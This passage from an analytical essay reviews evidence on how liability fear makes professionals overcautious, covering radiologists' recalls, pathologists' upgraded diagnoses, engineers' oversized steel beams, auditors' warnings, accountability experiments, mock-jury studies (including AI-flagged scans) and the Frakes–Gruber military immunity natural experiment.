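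Elmore and colleagues suggested two explanations for the mismatch. Radiologists may overestimate how much malpractice worries affect them. Or nearly all American radiologists may read defensively, whether or not they have been sued, so comparing the more worried with the less worried would show little difference. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, since it included only 124 radiologists and their recall rates varied widely.

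There is some evidence that radiologists share a fear of being sued. DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging* reports that in 2002 radiologists put their chance of being sued in the next five years at 41 per cent, while only 8 per cent had been sued in the previous five. In 2006 the figures were 35 and 10 per cent. A radiologist who overestimates the chance of a suit fourfold can be expected to set the threshold for recalling patients too low. If all radiologists make roughly the same mistake, their thresholds will all be too low by roughly the same amount.

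### Recall rates in America and Britain

If all American radiologists share a fear of being sued, testing for its effect requires comparing them with radiologists in another country. Recall rates are higher in the United States than elsewhere, including Britain. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice fears may initiate more false-positive mammograms in North America* describes a 2003 review in which Elmore and colleagues found that North American screening programmes produced a higher percentage of false alarms than similar programmes in other countries. They suggested that concern about litigation might contribute.

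But British screening also differs in ways unrelated to lawsuits. The national programme expects its units to recall fewer than 10 per cent of women at their first screening and sets a target of under 7 per cent, as Rajan and Sharma explain in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016* (2016). Only 19 of 80 units met the target three years running, but units still have to answer for recalling too many women. That gives their radiologists a reason, which malpractice suits do not, to avoid false rejections as well as missed cancers.

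British readers also get a lot of practice. Among the units that met the target, 67 per cent said that all of their readers interpreted at least 5,000 mammograms a year, compared with 44 per cent of the units that missed it. American evidence also suggests that volume matters. In a study by Diana Buist and colleagues, reported in Imaging Technology News (2011), radiologists who read more mammograms had significantly fewer false alarms, with no clear difference in the share of cancers they found. It looks as if they were better at telling cancers from harmless findings, because simply raising their threshold for raising an alarm would have made them miss more cancers.

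The gap between the two countries is compatible with a large effect of liability, a small one or none. Comparing the countries can't separate the effect of the courts from the effects of targets and training, and British patients can also sue over missed cancers.

Other American records do link fear of suits to behaviour. I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013) describes a study that matched doctors' answers to five questions about malpractice with insurance claims for their elderly patients who had come in with a new headache, chest pain or lower back pain. Doctors with a greater fear of suits ordered more tests and sent more patients to the emergency department. This is better evidence than a survey alone, because the claims record what the doctors did. It still doesn't show that the fear caused the tests, since an anxious temperament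 may lead a doctor both to worry about lawsuits and to order more tests.

The wider literature is also mixed. *Why clinicians overtest*, a review of 65 articles, found that 34 cited fear of litigation as a cause of unnecessary testing. Several studies found that doctors who worried more about litigation were more likely to order scans, but several others concluded that malpractice was not a major reason for ordering tests.

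### Pathologists and borderline diagnoses

Pathologists are closer to pure reviewers than most doctors are, because they judge a tissue sample and often never meet the patient. *Malpractice Concerns, Defensive Medicine, and the Histopathology Diagnosis of Melanocytic Skin Lesions* reports a survey of 207 American pathologists who interpret moles and melanomas. Of these, 95.2 per cent said that malpractice concerns led them to ask for a second opinion, more slides, more tissue or a specialised test, and 27.5 per cent said that these concerns pushed them towards a more severe diagnosis.

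Choosing the more severe label for the same slide lowers the threshold for calling a mole dangerous. In the survey, pathologists who reported assurance behaviour, such as getting second opinions or ordering extra tests, were also more likely to report upgrading their diagnoses in this way, with an odds ratio of 2.7. This suggests that gathering more evidence does not make pathologists feel less need to err on the severe side, although both habits may just reflect how worried a pathologist is.

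The pressure is probably greatest in cases that are hard to classify. Müller and colleagues give the example of Spitz lesions, which range from harmless moles to melanoma, with an uncertain category in between. Pathologists often find them difficult to tell apart. Giving a borderline lesion the more serious diagnosis can lead to wider surgery and years of check-ups.

HCPLive's *Does the Fear of a Malpractice Suit Change How Dermapathologists Practice* summarises an earlier survey in which breast pathologists also reported ordering extra stains, getting second reviews and choosing the more severe diagnosis in borderline cases, even when this had little medical value. *Why clinicians overtest* cites a study by Sanabria and colleagues, who found that pathologists concerned about litigation tended to need less evidence before diagnosing a malignant or indeterminate tumour. The theory predicts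 this shift in threshold, but none of these surveys checked how many of the upgraded diagnoses were wrong.

Being sued seems to affect doctors' behaviour less than worrying about it. MDedge's *Survey finds malpractice concerns increase dermatopathologist use of tests, recuts* reports no evidence that the skin pathologists' own experience of malpractice claims influenced their behaviour. Other people's lawsuits may affect doctors more than their own. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a 2026 survey of 128 Turkish emergency doctors, 83 per cent of those with a colleague who had been sued said they had reconsidered a medical decision for fear of litigation, compared with 54 per cent of the rest.

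### Engineers and spare steel

A structural engineer who specifies a heavier beam than the building needs is rejecting a lighter one that would have been safe. This is the closest equivalent in structural design to a false rejection, and researchers can measure it because the extra material stays in the building.

The utilisation ratio is the load effect that a beam has to resist divided by the most that the design code allows it to resist. A beam with a ratio of 1 only just complies, but it is still safe because the code includes safety margins. *Minimising energy in construction*, by Orr, Drewniok and colleagues, summarises two large studies of steel beams. Moynihan and Allwood examined 10,000 beams in real buildings and found an average ratio of 0.40 for strength. A beam with that ratio is two and a half times as strong as the code requires. Dunant and colleagues studied the designs of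 3,500 beams in 27 office and educational buildings and found that engineers seemed reluctant to go above 0.80.

These calculations also use generous loads. Design codes typically set the load for an office floor at 2 to 3 kilonewtons per square metre, roughly the weight of three or four people on every square metre. Surveys of real offices regularly find an average of about 0.5. A beam can therefore have plenty of spare strength even when its utilisation ratio is 1.

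Spare capacity can be measured, but whether liability causes it has to be inferred. The most direct evidence on liability comes from *Individual Liability and the Development of Defensive Engineering in Professional Practice* (2020), an exploratory survey of 275 Australian engineers. The researchers were interested in the growing tendency to punish individual engineers after major failures such as the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout. They based their questions on what was known about defensive medicine, and the Queensland division of Engineers Australia, a professional body, helped distribute the survey.

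The engineers considered their personal liability and acted defensively often enough for the researchers to call defensive engineering "established behavior". They responded mainly by using extra resources and relying more on routine. Extra resources might mean another check, which can catch a mistake, or a stronger component, which only makes mistakes matter less. Following routine takes little effort and makes an engineer easier to defend in court, but it can discourage a lighter or more inventive design. The researchers thought some defensive practices were more insidious in medicine than in engineering.

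The sample is a weak point because engineers with strong feelings about liability were presumably more willing than others to answer a questionnaire about it. The researchers thank the many respondents who saw the survey as a way to contribute to the profession's future.

*Revisiting the Roles of Structural Engineering Design Professionals under Their Increasing Risks* (2020), a literature review, argues that structural engineers lack proper legal protection and have become more conservative as a result, which leads to less innovation and less economical design. This is plausible, but the review does not measure how much material is wasted.

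### What else could explain the spare steel

Orr and colleagues surveyed practitioners about material efficiency, and liability was not a theme. They emailed about 3,000 people in construction and design and received 129 complete responses, roughly three-quarters of them from the UK. They asked how strong respondents would make a beam that had to resist a bending force of 200 kilonewton-metres, with all the safety factors already included. Sixty-nine per cent chose a figure above 200. The average was 224, or 12 per cent more than necessary, excluding the seven respondents who chose a beam that was too weak.

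That margin is fairly modest compared with the one in real buildings, where beams can on average carry far more than the code requires. Engineers' caution about individual beams, whatever its motive, seems to explain only a small part of the spare steel. The comparison is rough, since engineers who answer a survey about efficiency may use steel more sparingly than most, but it suggests that there are other causes elsewhere in the design process.

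Standardisation is probably one of the largest reasons engineers use stronger beams than they need. Survey respondents saw a floor plan with many beams of different lengths and said how many sets of calculations they would do to size them. The median answer was ten. Most of those who explained their answer said they would group similar beams, making every beam in a group as strong as the most heavily loaded one needs to be. Steel also comes in catalogue sizes, so an engineer often has to pick the next size up. Grouping saves design time and makes a building easier to put up, and 82 per cent of respondents agreed that the design team values an easily built structure above an efficient one.

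Stiffness requirements are another cause of excess strength. Among the beams that Dunant and colleagues studied, 63 per cent were sized mainly to meet limits on things like sagging and vibration. A beam that is stiff enough to stop a floor from bouncing may be much stronger than it needs to be, even if nobody was overcautious about collapse.

Engineers also expect plans to change. When Orr and colleagues asked for the main reason a part would be stronger than required, 30 per cent said the span, load or layout might change before construction, and 17 per cent said the building might change use later. Another 19 per cent liked to have some spare capacity "just in case", which could cover fear of a lawsuit, ordinary prudence or habit. Liability was not on the list of answers, so the survey can't show how many would have picked it. When asked about the possible drawbacks of a rule that would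 cap spare capacity, respondents did write in legal action as one of several business risks.

There is little evidence on how fees affect design. Under a fixed fee, the engineer bears the cost of extra calculation while the client pays for extra steel, which should encourage oversizing. One respondent worried that spending more time on calculations would leave less for the rest of the job and lead to more mistakes. Dunant and colleagues found no correlation between the price of a steel structure per square metre and how much of its beams' capacity was used. Orr and colleagues take this to mean that the budget need not limit efficiency, but the price of a structure is not the designer's fee, so the finding doesn't show whether fees affect oversizing.

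Orr and colleagues also asked engineers whether they would do anything differently if they were designing their own house, which gives a rough test of the liability explanation because there is no client to sue them. Sixty-three per cent said no. Of the 44 who described what they would change, only seven said they would use the beams closer to their limits, and three said they would leave more spare capacity. Others mentioned having better control over the loads or more certainty about them. If fear of clients' lawsuits were the main reason for oversizing, more engineers should have wanted less spare capacity in their own house. But the question was hypothetical, and people may have other reasons to be cautious about their own family's house.

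Liability could still matter because engineers have little reason to avoid overdesign. Orr and colleagues point out that designers face no significant penalty for it, and 71 per cent of respondents disagreed that clients normally see how efficiently a design uses its material. The frame makes up only about a tenth of a typical building's cost. When a reviewer faces almost no penalty for a false rejection, the theory predicts a very low threshold for rejecting, even if the legal risk is small. Making engineers harder to sue might therefore save little steel unless somebody also begins to care about the waste.

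### Why the answers can be too high or too low

Survey answers depend partly on what the researchers ask about. The Australian engineers were asked about liability and reported a lot of defensive practice, while the engineers whom Orr and colleagues asked about material efficiency mostly talked about layout changes and ease of construction. Both groups may have answered honestly, because people are more likely to recognize a motive in themselves when the question mentions it.

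Some well-known figures describe what doctors believe about other doctors. KFF Health News' *Survey Of Doctors Suggests Widespread 'Defensive Medicine'* (2010) reports that 91 per cent of the 2,416 respondents believed that their colleagues practised defensive medicine. Newspapers that year reported this as 91 per cent of American doctors practising it. Medical Economics' *Physicians attribute higher costs to defensive medicine* describes a survey by Gallup and Jackson Healthcare of 462 doctors, who attributed 26 per cent of all American health spending to defensive medicine but thought it cost less in their own practices.

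Doctors are similarly reluctant to admit that money influences them. In a 2011 survey of primary-care doctors, 3 per cent said that financial considerations affected their own decisions, while 62 per cent thought that they affected specialists, according to HealthWorks Collective's *Medical malpractice fear drives doctors to order too many tests*. An unnecessary scan often earns somebody a fee as well as offering legal protection. If doctors admit to fear of lawsuits more readily than to financial motives, surveys will attribute some tests to liability when payment was the cause.

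Doctors' organisations also have a political stake in the survey results. They have long campaigned for "tort reform", meaning laws that make malpractice suits harder to bring or less costly to lose, and evidence of widespread defensive medicine helps their case. In the 2010 survey, 90.7 per cent of doctors said they needed better protection against unwarranted suits, according to Mount Sinai's *Vast Majority of Physicians Practice “Defensive Medicine” According to New Physician Survey*. Diagnostic Imaging's *Malpractice data challenge defensive radiology stance* (2005) reports that the American College of Radiology intended to keep lobbying even after data suggested radiologists faced fewer suits than some analysts had claimed. Critics of the surveys have a stake too. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes limits on malpractice suits, calls the surveys unreliable in *The Doctored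 Crisis* (2011) and blames excessive testing mainly on doctors' financial incentives.

Reported defensiveness also varies little with legal risk. According to MDedge's *Second thought*, 68 per cent of doctors reported defensive practice in the five American states where they were most likely to be sued, compared with 64 per cent in the five where they were least likely to be. In Egypt, Tawfik, ElZoghby and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between surgeons and other doctors (*Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine*). Perhaps doctors say they are defensive whatever the law is, or perhaps their fear is real but depends more on stories about lawsuits than on the odds of being sued. In the second case, a change in the law might take years to affect how doctors practise.

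Surveys can also miss defensive behaviour that has become normal. Studdert and colleagues warned of "intensity creep", in which a low-value test becomes more likely to be the legal standard of care as doctors order it more often. A young doctor who learns to order that test for every headache won't call it defensive, because leaving it out would now be bad practice.

Engineers also seem to underestimate how cautious they are. In the survey by Orr and colleagues, 55 per cent agreed that each part of their designs was normally used to nearly its full capacity, which the measurements of real buildings contradict. Yet 52 per cent later said that the parts in their finished designs never or almost never had exactly the strength required. Many were apparently leaving large margins without thinking of their designs as inefficient.

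Any estimate of how much care is defensive needs a comparison, and surveys rarely specify one. A doctor who says that fear of malpractice makes her order more tests might mean more than she would order if nobody could sue her, or more than she would order if courts were fairer. *Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* linked doctors' stated fears to their elderly patients' bills and put defensive medicine at between 8 and 20 per cent of costs, depending on the comparison. The 20 per cent figure is based on a comparison with doctors who have no malpractice concerns at all. The researchers doubted that removing all such concerns would be desirable, because some outside pressure to avoid medical errors is useful.

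## Laboratory experiments on reviewers who must answer for their decisions

Experiments provide the comparison that surveys lack. Researchers randomly assign reviewers to two groups, give both groups the same case, and tell only one that a lawsuit is likely. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the threat caused the difference. The drawback is that nobody in the experiment faces a real lawsuit.

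Blay (2005), in *Independence Threats, Litigation Risk, and the Auditor's Decision Process*, ran such an experiment on the going-concern decision. Auditors reviewed information about a struggling client online and proposed an audit report, while Blay tracked what information they gathered and how they evaluated it. He separately varied the risk of litigation and the risk of losing the client.

Auditors facing a high risk of litigation were more likely to propose a report with a warning. Before deciding, they also saw fewer signs in the same evidence that the company would survive. Auditors who feared losing the client saw more such signs and were less likely to propose a warning.

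### When the belief moves too

The threshold rule assumes that liability changes only the point at which a reviewer rejects, not the reviewer's estimate of the probability of a defect. Blay's auditors changed their estimates as well. Suppose an auditor warns when the chance of failure passes 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If liability doubles his loss from a missed failure, his threshold falls to odds of 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. If fear also makes him estimate the odds of failure at twice what the evidence supports, he will warn when the evidence supports odds of only 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent.

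Counting an auditor's errors can't show whether he has lowered his threshold for warning or come to see failure as more likely, because doubling the odds he perceives leads to exactly the same warnings as doubling the weight he gives to a miss. The difference matters to anyone who relies on his estimate of the risk. An auditor who has only lowered his threshold can still tell a lender that a company has a 10 per cent chance of failing, whereas one who sees the odds as doubled will sincerely say 18 per cent.

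This also makes the surveys harder to interpret. A pathologist who gives a borderline mole the more serious label may sincerely think it looks worse, and would then answer "no" when a researcher asks whether fear of lawsuits influenced her. Blay's experiment can't show whether the extra warnings were mistakes, though, because it used a single struggling client, and one case isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

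### Laboratory audit markets

Other researchers have built small markets in which people play auditors for money under different liability rules. In *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior*, Zhang, Church and Ackert (1998) recruited 72 students to bid for the job of investigating a project for a computerised buyer. Half of the projects were bad and would lose the buyer $10. A student who investigated quickly paid $0.50 and had a 60 per cent chance of passing a bad project as good. Investigating carefully cost more but reduced that chance to 40 per cent. It also reduced the chance that a student who had passed a bad project would be accountable for the loss, from 90 per cent to 40 per cent.

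The researchers varied the price of a careful investigation and the rule for legal costs. Under the American rule each side pays its own costs, and under the British rule the loser pays both sides' costs. Once legal costs were included, being careful was the cheaper choice on average at $1.50, but not at $2.50 or $3.50.

| Price of a careful investigation | Cheaper choice on average | How often students were careful, American rule | How often students were careful, British rule |
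|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Careful | Slightly over half | Slightly under half |
| $2.50 | Quick | Slightly under a third | Slightly under half |
| $3.50 | Quick | Slightly under a third | Under a tenth |

Students would have minimized their costs by taking care every time in the top row and never in the other rows, but they made mistakes in both directions. The most striking result is in the top right cell, where students chose care less than half the time even though it saved an average of 90 cents per job. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people find uncertain legal costs hard to estimate, and that the British rule made this harder. In Calfee and Craswell's theory, uncertainty about the law can push people into taking too much care, but only if they can work out roughly what care is worth.

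The students also had little to lose, since they received $10 for finishing and did not have to cover any losses. Koch and Schunk's *The case for limited auditor liability* describes an experiment in which people could lose their own money. They put more effort into the audit than was efficient when their liability was unlimited, but a limit on liability could bring effort to the efficient level. The published version, *Limiting Liability?*, reports that unlimited liability also made people more averse to risk and to ambiguity (not knowing the odds). The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but excess care may well depend on whether a loss can really hurt the reviewer.

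King and Schwartz (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability*, compared four legal regimes. The auditor was liable either for any failure (strict liability) or only for careless ones (negligence), and damages either equaled the investor's loss or were independent of the amount invested. Choices mostly moved in the direction theory predicted, but not by the predicted amounts. Under strict liability with damages equal to the loss, participants playing auditors predicted investment most accurately but were least likely to choose the most profitable response. King and Schwartz inferred that something other than money was probably affecting the participants' choices.

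*Experimental Evidence of the Impact of Increasing Auditors' Legal Liability* (Yu, 2001) compared low, medium and high penalties. Audit failures became less frequent as liability rose, but the change was not statistically significant. Firms' new investments rose significantly between low and medium liability, then fell significantly between medium and high. Yu therefore warned that the harm from very high liability may outweigh its benefit. This is close to the claim that liability does more harm than good, although investment can fall without any reviewer rejecting a sound project.

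Markets of this kind are better evidence about effort than about caution. The students in the game run by Zhang and colleagues chose only how hard to look, and the computer then produced the report. They couldn't protect themselves by rejecting a doubtful project, which is the easiest defence available to many real reviewers.

### Judged on the result or on the method

The threat of a lawsuit creates what psychologists call accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to somebody. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know from the start that they will answer to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose views they don't know. A pathologist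 who expects to answer only for missed melanomas is not in that position, because she already knows which diagnosis is safer for her.

Later work has concentrated on whether the audience judges how people reached a decision (process accountability) or whether the decision turned out right (outcome accountability). In negligence cases, courts officially judge the process, by deciding whether the reviewer took reasonable care, but hindsight shifts their judgment towards the outcome.

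Most laboratory experiments favour holding people accountable for their process rather than for their outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists experiments in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly, put less additional money into failing investments and give better-calibrated probabilities (when they said 30 per cent, the event happened closer to 30 per cent of the time). One explanation is that people become anxious and rigid when they must answer for results they can't control, but can think about the problem if they know a defensible method will protect them. One exception is an experiment by de Langhe and colleagues, in which outcome accountability helped on tasks that required people to judge a pattern as a whole. Reading a tissue sample may be more like those tasks than like adding up a list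 of symptoms.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to workplaces. In the typical experiment, people under process accountability don't know which methods the evaluator approves of, so they think hard about everything. An auditor or doctor knows the approved method and can just follow it, as the Australian engineers did when they relied more on routine in response to liability. The experimenters also tended to offer the process group a respectful interview about their reasoning and the outcome group a cash bonus, so some of the benefit of process accountability may have come from the respectful treatment.

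In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested the question over ten months instead of one sitting. They had 1,850 volunteers forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and randomly assigned them to different scoring systems. They scored the outcome group on accuracy. They scored the process group partly on activity, such as how often members updated a forecast and how many links they cited, and partly on how useful other forecasters found their reasoning. They scored a hybrid group on both accuracy and process.

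Judging forecasters on outcomes produced more accurate forecasts than judging them on process. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.5 for one who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question. The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.277, those of the hybrid group 0.297 and those of the process group 0.330. However, the process group wrote explanations that helped other people more.

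This doesn't support liability, because the Brier score penalises false alarms and misses equally. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance to something that doesn't happen loses as much as one who gives 10 per cent to something that does. If the researchers had penalised only the disasters that people failed to predict, the best strategy would have been to predict disaster every time. The forecasters also learned quickly whether they were right, because about three of their questions were resolved each month, while a doctor may be sued for malpractice years after the diagnosis.

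It is still unclear which system improves discrimination, the ability to tell riskier companies from safer ones. Discrimination is a different skill from calibration, because a forecaster who gives every company the average failure rate is well calibrated but can't tell one company from another. The Brier score combines the two, so a better score could come from an improvement in either.

### Scepticism that finds nothing

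An auditor's supervisors judge his work long before a court does. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked auditors to evaluate a junior colleague who had investigated something odd in a client's accounts. The colleague's conduct was the same in every version and was appropriate given what he knew. Evaluators rewarded him if the investigation uncovered a misstatement and marked him down if the oddity had an innocent explanation.

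According to IFAC, the international accountants' federation, the penalty persisted even when the evaluator had been kept informed and had approved the investigation. *A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* (2019) repeated the result in another experiment. The researchers suspected that the penalty was partly due to extra testing usually exceeding the budgeted hours, but their attempt to reduce it failed.

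Rewarding auditors for investigating can make them less sceptical. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (2021), found that auditors who received a reward for a justified but fruitless investigation became less alert to warning signs on later tasks, and less willing to report serious ones to their managers. The auditors seem to have treated the reward as a lucky gain they didn't want to risk. When a supervisor rewarded such investigations consistently, auditors became more sceptical.

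So a junior auditor faces a penalty for raising a concern that comes to nothing, while his firm could be sued if he says nothing and the accounts are wrong. His evaluation comes soon and affects his promotion, whereas a lawsuit is unlikely and mostly the firm's problem. Liability may therefore counteract a strong habit of keeping quiet. But if the penalty discourages him from investigating, he learns less and may still protect himself with a vague warning.

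### What mock jurors punish

Reviewers respond to what they think a court will do, and mock-jury experiments test whether they have reason to worry. In *How Management Disclosure and Auditor Disclosure Affect Auditor Liability*, Owens, Saunders and colleagues (2024) told participants about an auditor who gave no going-concern warning about a company that then failed. Participants blamed the auditor more if the company's managers had disclosed substantial doubt about its survival. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* gives Sears as a real example. Sears's managers disclosed such doubt, but its auditor, Deloitte, issued a standard report, and the company later went bankrupt.

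Even when managers disclosed nothing, participants blamed the auditor more under the newer accounting standard, which requires managers to formally assess whether the company can survive. They blamed the auditor less if the auditor had discussed the company's survival in the audit report as a "critical audit matter", a section describing an especially difficult part of the audit. Alderman similarly found in *A plea for transparency* that voluntary warnings about weak financial controls reduced auditors' liability for missing a fraud. An auditor can therefore gain some protection by disclosing more, whether or not the disclosure is useful to investors.

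Radiologists face a similar problem when software has already flagged a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who presented more than 1,300 members of the public with cases in which a radiologist had missed something. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. Nearly three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when AI had found the bleed, compared with half when the AI had missed it too and just over 56 per cent when the case didn't mention AI.

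Taken literally, these figures mean that the AI's flag raises the expected legal cost of a miss by about a third. By the threshold rule, a radiologist who would otherwise act on a 10 per cent chance of bleeding should now act on just under 8 per cent. The change is modest, and the flag is also evidence that the patient is bleeding. The lower threshold could still add many false alarms if the software flags many healthy patients.

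Information about the software's mistakes helped radiologists. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. The radiologist's method also mattered in a second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in which the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleed. Of the 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked once, after seeing the flag, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent of the 140 who read that he had looked both before and after. Participants gave the radiologist credit for the extra reading even though it hadn't helped the patient.

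Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong reasons not to contradict the software, and that patients undergo needless scans and worry as a result. This is plausible, but the experiments tested only jurors' reactions to radiologists who had missed something. The researchers didn't observe radiologists or ask jurors about one who had followed the software when it flagged a scan wrongly.

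Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that jurors can also hold an auditor to a different standard of care depending on how bad the consequences of an audit failure are. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) show in a theoretical model that stronger hindsight bias in verdicts makes auditors more careful only while the bias is mild. If judges demand too much, auditors stop trying to meet the standard and choose the level of care that minimises their own effort and expected damages combined.

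A mock jury's verdict still doesn't closely match what a reviewer has to fear. Most suits against auditors settle, although *Headed for trial?* (Gies College of Business, 2024), which reports interviews with 39 audit litigators, explains that lawyers base settlements on the verdict they expect. An insurer may then pay most of the bill. The reviewer's own losses are higher premiums, months spent on the case and career damage, none of which a mock jury can estimate.

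## Natural experiments: doctors who can and cannot be sued

Every US state has passed some law that makes malpractice suits harder for patients to win or less costly for doctors to lose, and military hospitals treat some patients who can sue alongside others who can't. Researchers compare how doctors treat patients under the different rules. Because the rules weren't assigned at random, researchers also need a second comparison to show how treatment would have differed anyway.

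Suppose that scans per 100 patients rise from 20 to 26 in a state that has limited malpractice suits, and from 20 to 28 in a neighbouring state that hasn't. The increase is two scans per 100 patients smaller in the first state, and researchers would attribute that difference to the law. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if scanning would have risen by the same amount in both states without the law. That assumption may not hold here, because states tend to pass these laws when they think malpractice risk has risen sharply (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*).

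The laws also differ greatly in strength. A patient might lose $200,000 in earnings because of a doctor's carelessness, and a jury might want to award another $1 million for pain and suffering.

| Rule | What the patient must prove | Most the patient can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The doctor failed to take reasonable care | $1.2 million |
| Ordinary negligence, with a $250,000 cap on non-economic damages | The doctor failed to take reasonable care | $450,000 |
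| Gross negligence | The doctor consciously disregarded the need for care, knowing that serious injury was likely | $1.2 million |
| Immunity | The patient cannot sue | Nothing |

A cap on non-economic damages (money for pain and suffering) makes losing a case cheaper, but the doctor still has to go through the case. Even so, caps do seem to reduce malpractice risk. Among the better-designed studies of caps and of tort reform in general, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings of lower risk, measured by claims, insurance premiums or doctors' own perceptions, and three of no change.

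### Heart patients in the 1980s

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used the records of all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans. According to a Hoover Institution chapter (2005), the patients were in hospital with a new heart attack or new ischaemic heart disease, a milder form of the same illness, and the legal reforms dated from 1985 to 1990.

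Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors, such as caps on damages, cut medical spending by 5 to 9 per cent without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Kessler and McClellan concluded that the reforms had reduced defensive medicine. If doctors stop providing some care and patients do no worse, the care was probably worth little. Most later studies rely on the same inference, which is reliable only if they measure patients' outcomes well.

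The size of the saving is open to doubt. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) reports that the Congressional Budget Office found a similar 5.2 per cent drop in Medicare's hospital spending. When the office accounted for hospital prices before 1984, the year Medicare changed how it paid hospitals, the estimate shrank to 1.6 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Kessler and McClellan's data also start in 1984, so the payment change may have inflated their figure too.

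### Soldiers and their families

The American armed forces provide a stronger test. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that the government is not liable when negligence by others in the armed forces injures someone on active duty. An active-duty soldier therefore can't sue over careless treatment in a military hospital. The soldier's spouse can sue over their own careless treatment in the same hospital, and either of them can sue over careless treatment in a civilian hospital.

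Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, used these rules to estimate how doctors treat patients who cannot sue at all. They studied about 2.45 million hospital admissions between 2003 and 2013. They first compared how intensively soldiers were treated on base and off base. They then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places, because military hospitals may treat everyone less intensively. If soldiers' care were 8 per cent less intensive on base and other patients' care 3 per cent less, immunity would account for the remaining 5 percentage points.

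Inpatient spending was about 5 per cent lower for patients who couldn't sue. The effect on diagnosis was much larger, with 22 per cent less testing for these patients, according to NBER.

Patients partly choose where to go, and those who choose a civilian hospital may be sicker. Frakes and Gruber therefore studied base hospital closures, which pushed patients into civilian care. Their online appendix lists 15 closures, most of them under a national programme for shutting or merging bases. A closure reduced nearby residents' chance of receiving inpatient care at any military hospital by 23 per cent, both for soldiers and for other patients. Soldiers' hospital care became 3 to 4 per cent more intensive relative to other patients' care in the same year that patients moved to civilian hospitals.

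The result held in several other checks. One covered only urgent conditions, defined as those with at least a fifth of admissions at weekends. (An even spread through the week would put 29 per cent at weekends, but admissions that can wait cluster on weekdays.) Patients with urgent conditions have less time to choose a hospital, and immunity reduced the intensity of their care by 1.6 to 4.3 per cent, depending on the method. LaPointe reports in *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* that the effect was also stronger in states without caps on non-economic damages. That fits the liability explanation, because soldiers who move to civilian hospitals pose a greater legal risk in those states.

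Frakes and Gruber still call their evidence "suggestive", with good reason. The comparison with other patients has to remove every difference between military and civilian hospitals except liability. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found that maternity care off base was slightly more intensive and had notably better outcomes, so the hospitals do differ in other ways. These differences would distort the result only if they affected soldiers and families unequally, for example if military doctors treated soldiers differently because a commander was waiting for them to return to duty.

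The estimate also depends on the comparison group. When Frakes and Gruber added children and people over 60 to the sample, the estimated effect ranged from about 4 to 13 per cent.

The closure figures are also hard to reconcile. A closure moved only about 13 in every 100 nearby soldiers who needed a hospital into civilian care, but the 3 to 4 per cent rise in intensity of care is an average over all 100. If the threat of a lawsuit explained the whole rise, care for the soldiers who moved would have become roughly a quarter more intensive, far more than the headline 5 per cent. Perhaps closures also changed soldiers' care in some other way.

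A likely error in the opposite direction comes from doctors who treat mostly soldiers and may carry the same habits over to the soldiers' families. This would narrow the gap between the two groups and make the estimate too low.

Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from doctors' immunity, though NBER adds that the researchers didn't regard these results as conclusive. The patients were mostly healthy. Only 0.47 per cent died within 90 days and 0.84 per cent within a year, so a 10 per cent rise in 90-day deaths would mean only about five more per 10,000 admissions. Unplanned readmissions within 30 days (4 per cent) and patient safety incidents (1.5 per cent) were more common and so easier to study. None of these measures would necessarily show the harm from a small tumour missed because a doctor didn't order a scan, since the tumour might take years to cause harm.

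Military doctors are also more likely than others to receive a salary. A surgeon paid for each procedure has a reason to do more besides the fear of being sued, and it isn't obvious how the two reasons combine. The size of the effect is also open to interpretation. The working paper called malpractice pressure a "key determinant" of how American doctors treat patients, but *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview with the researchers, describes its impact on spending as limited. Five per cent of hospital spending is a lot of money, but much less than the quarter or so that doctors attribute to defensive medicine in some surveys.

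### When a lawsuit threatens the doctor who acts

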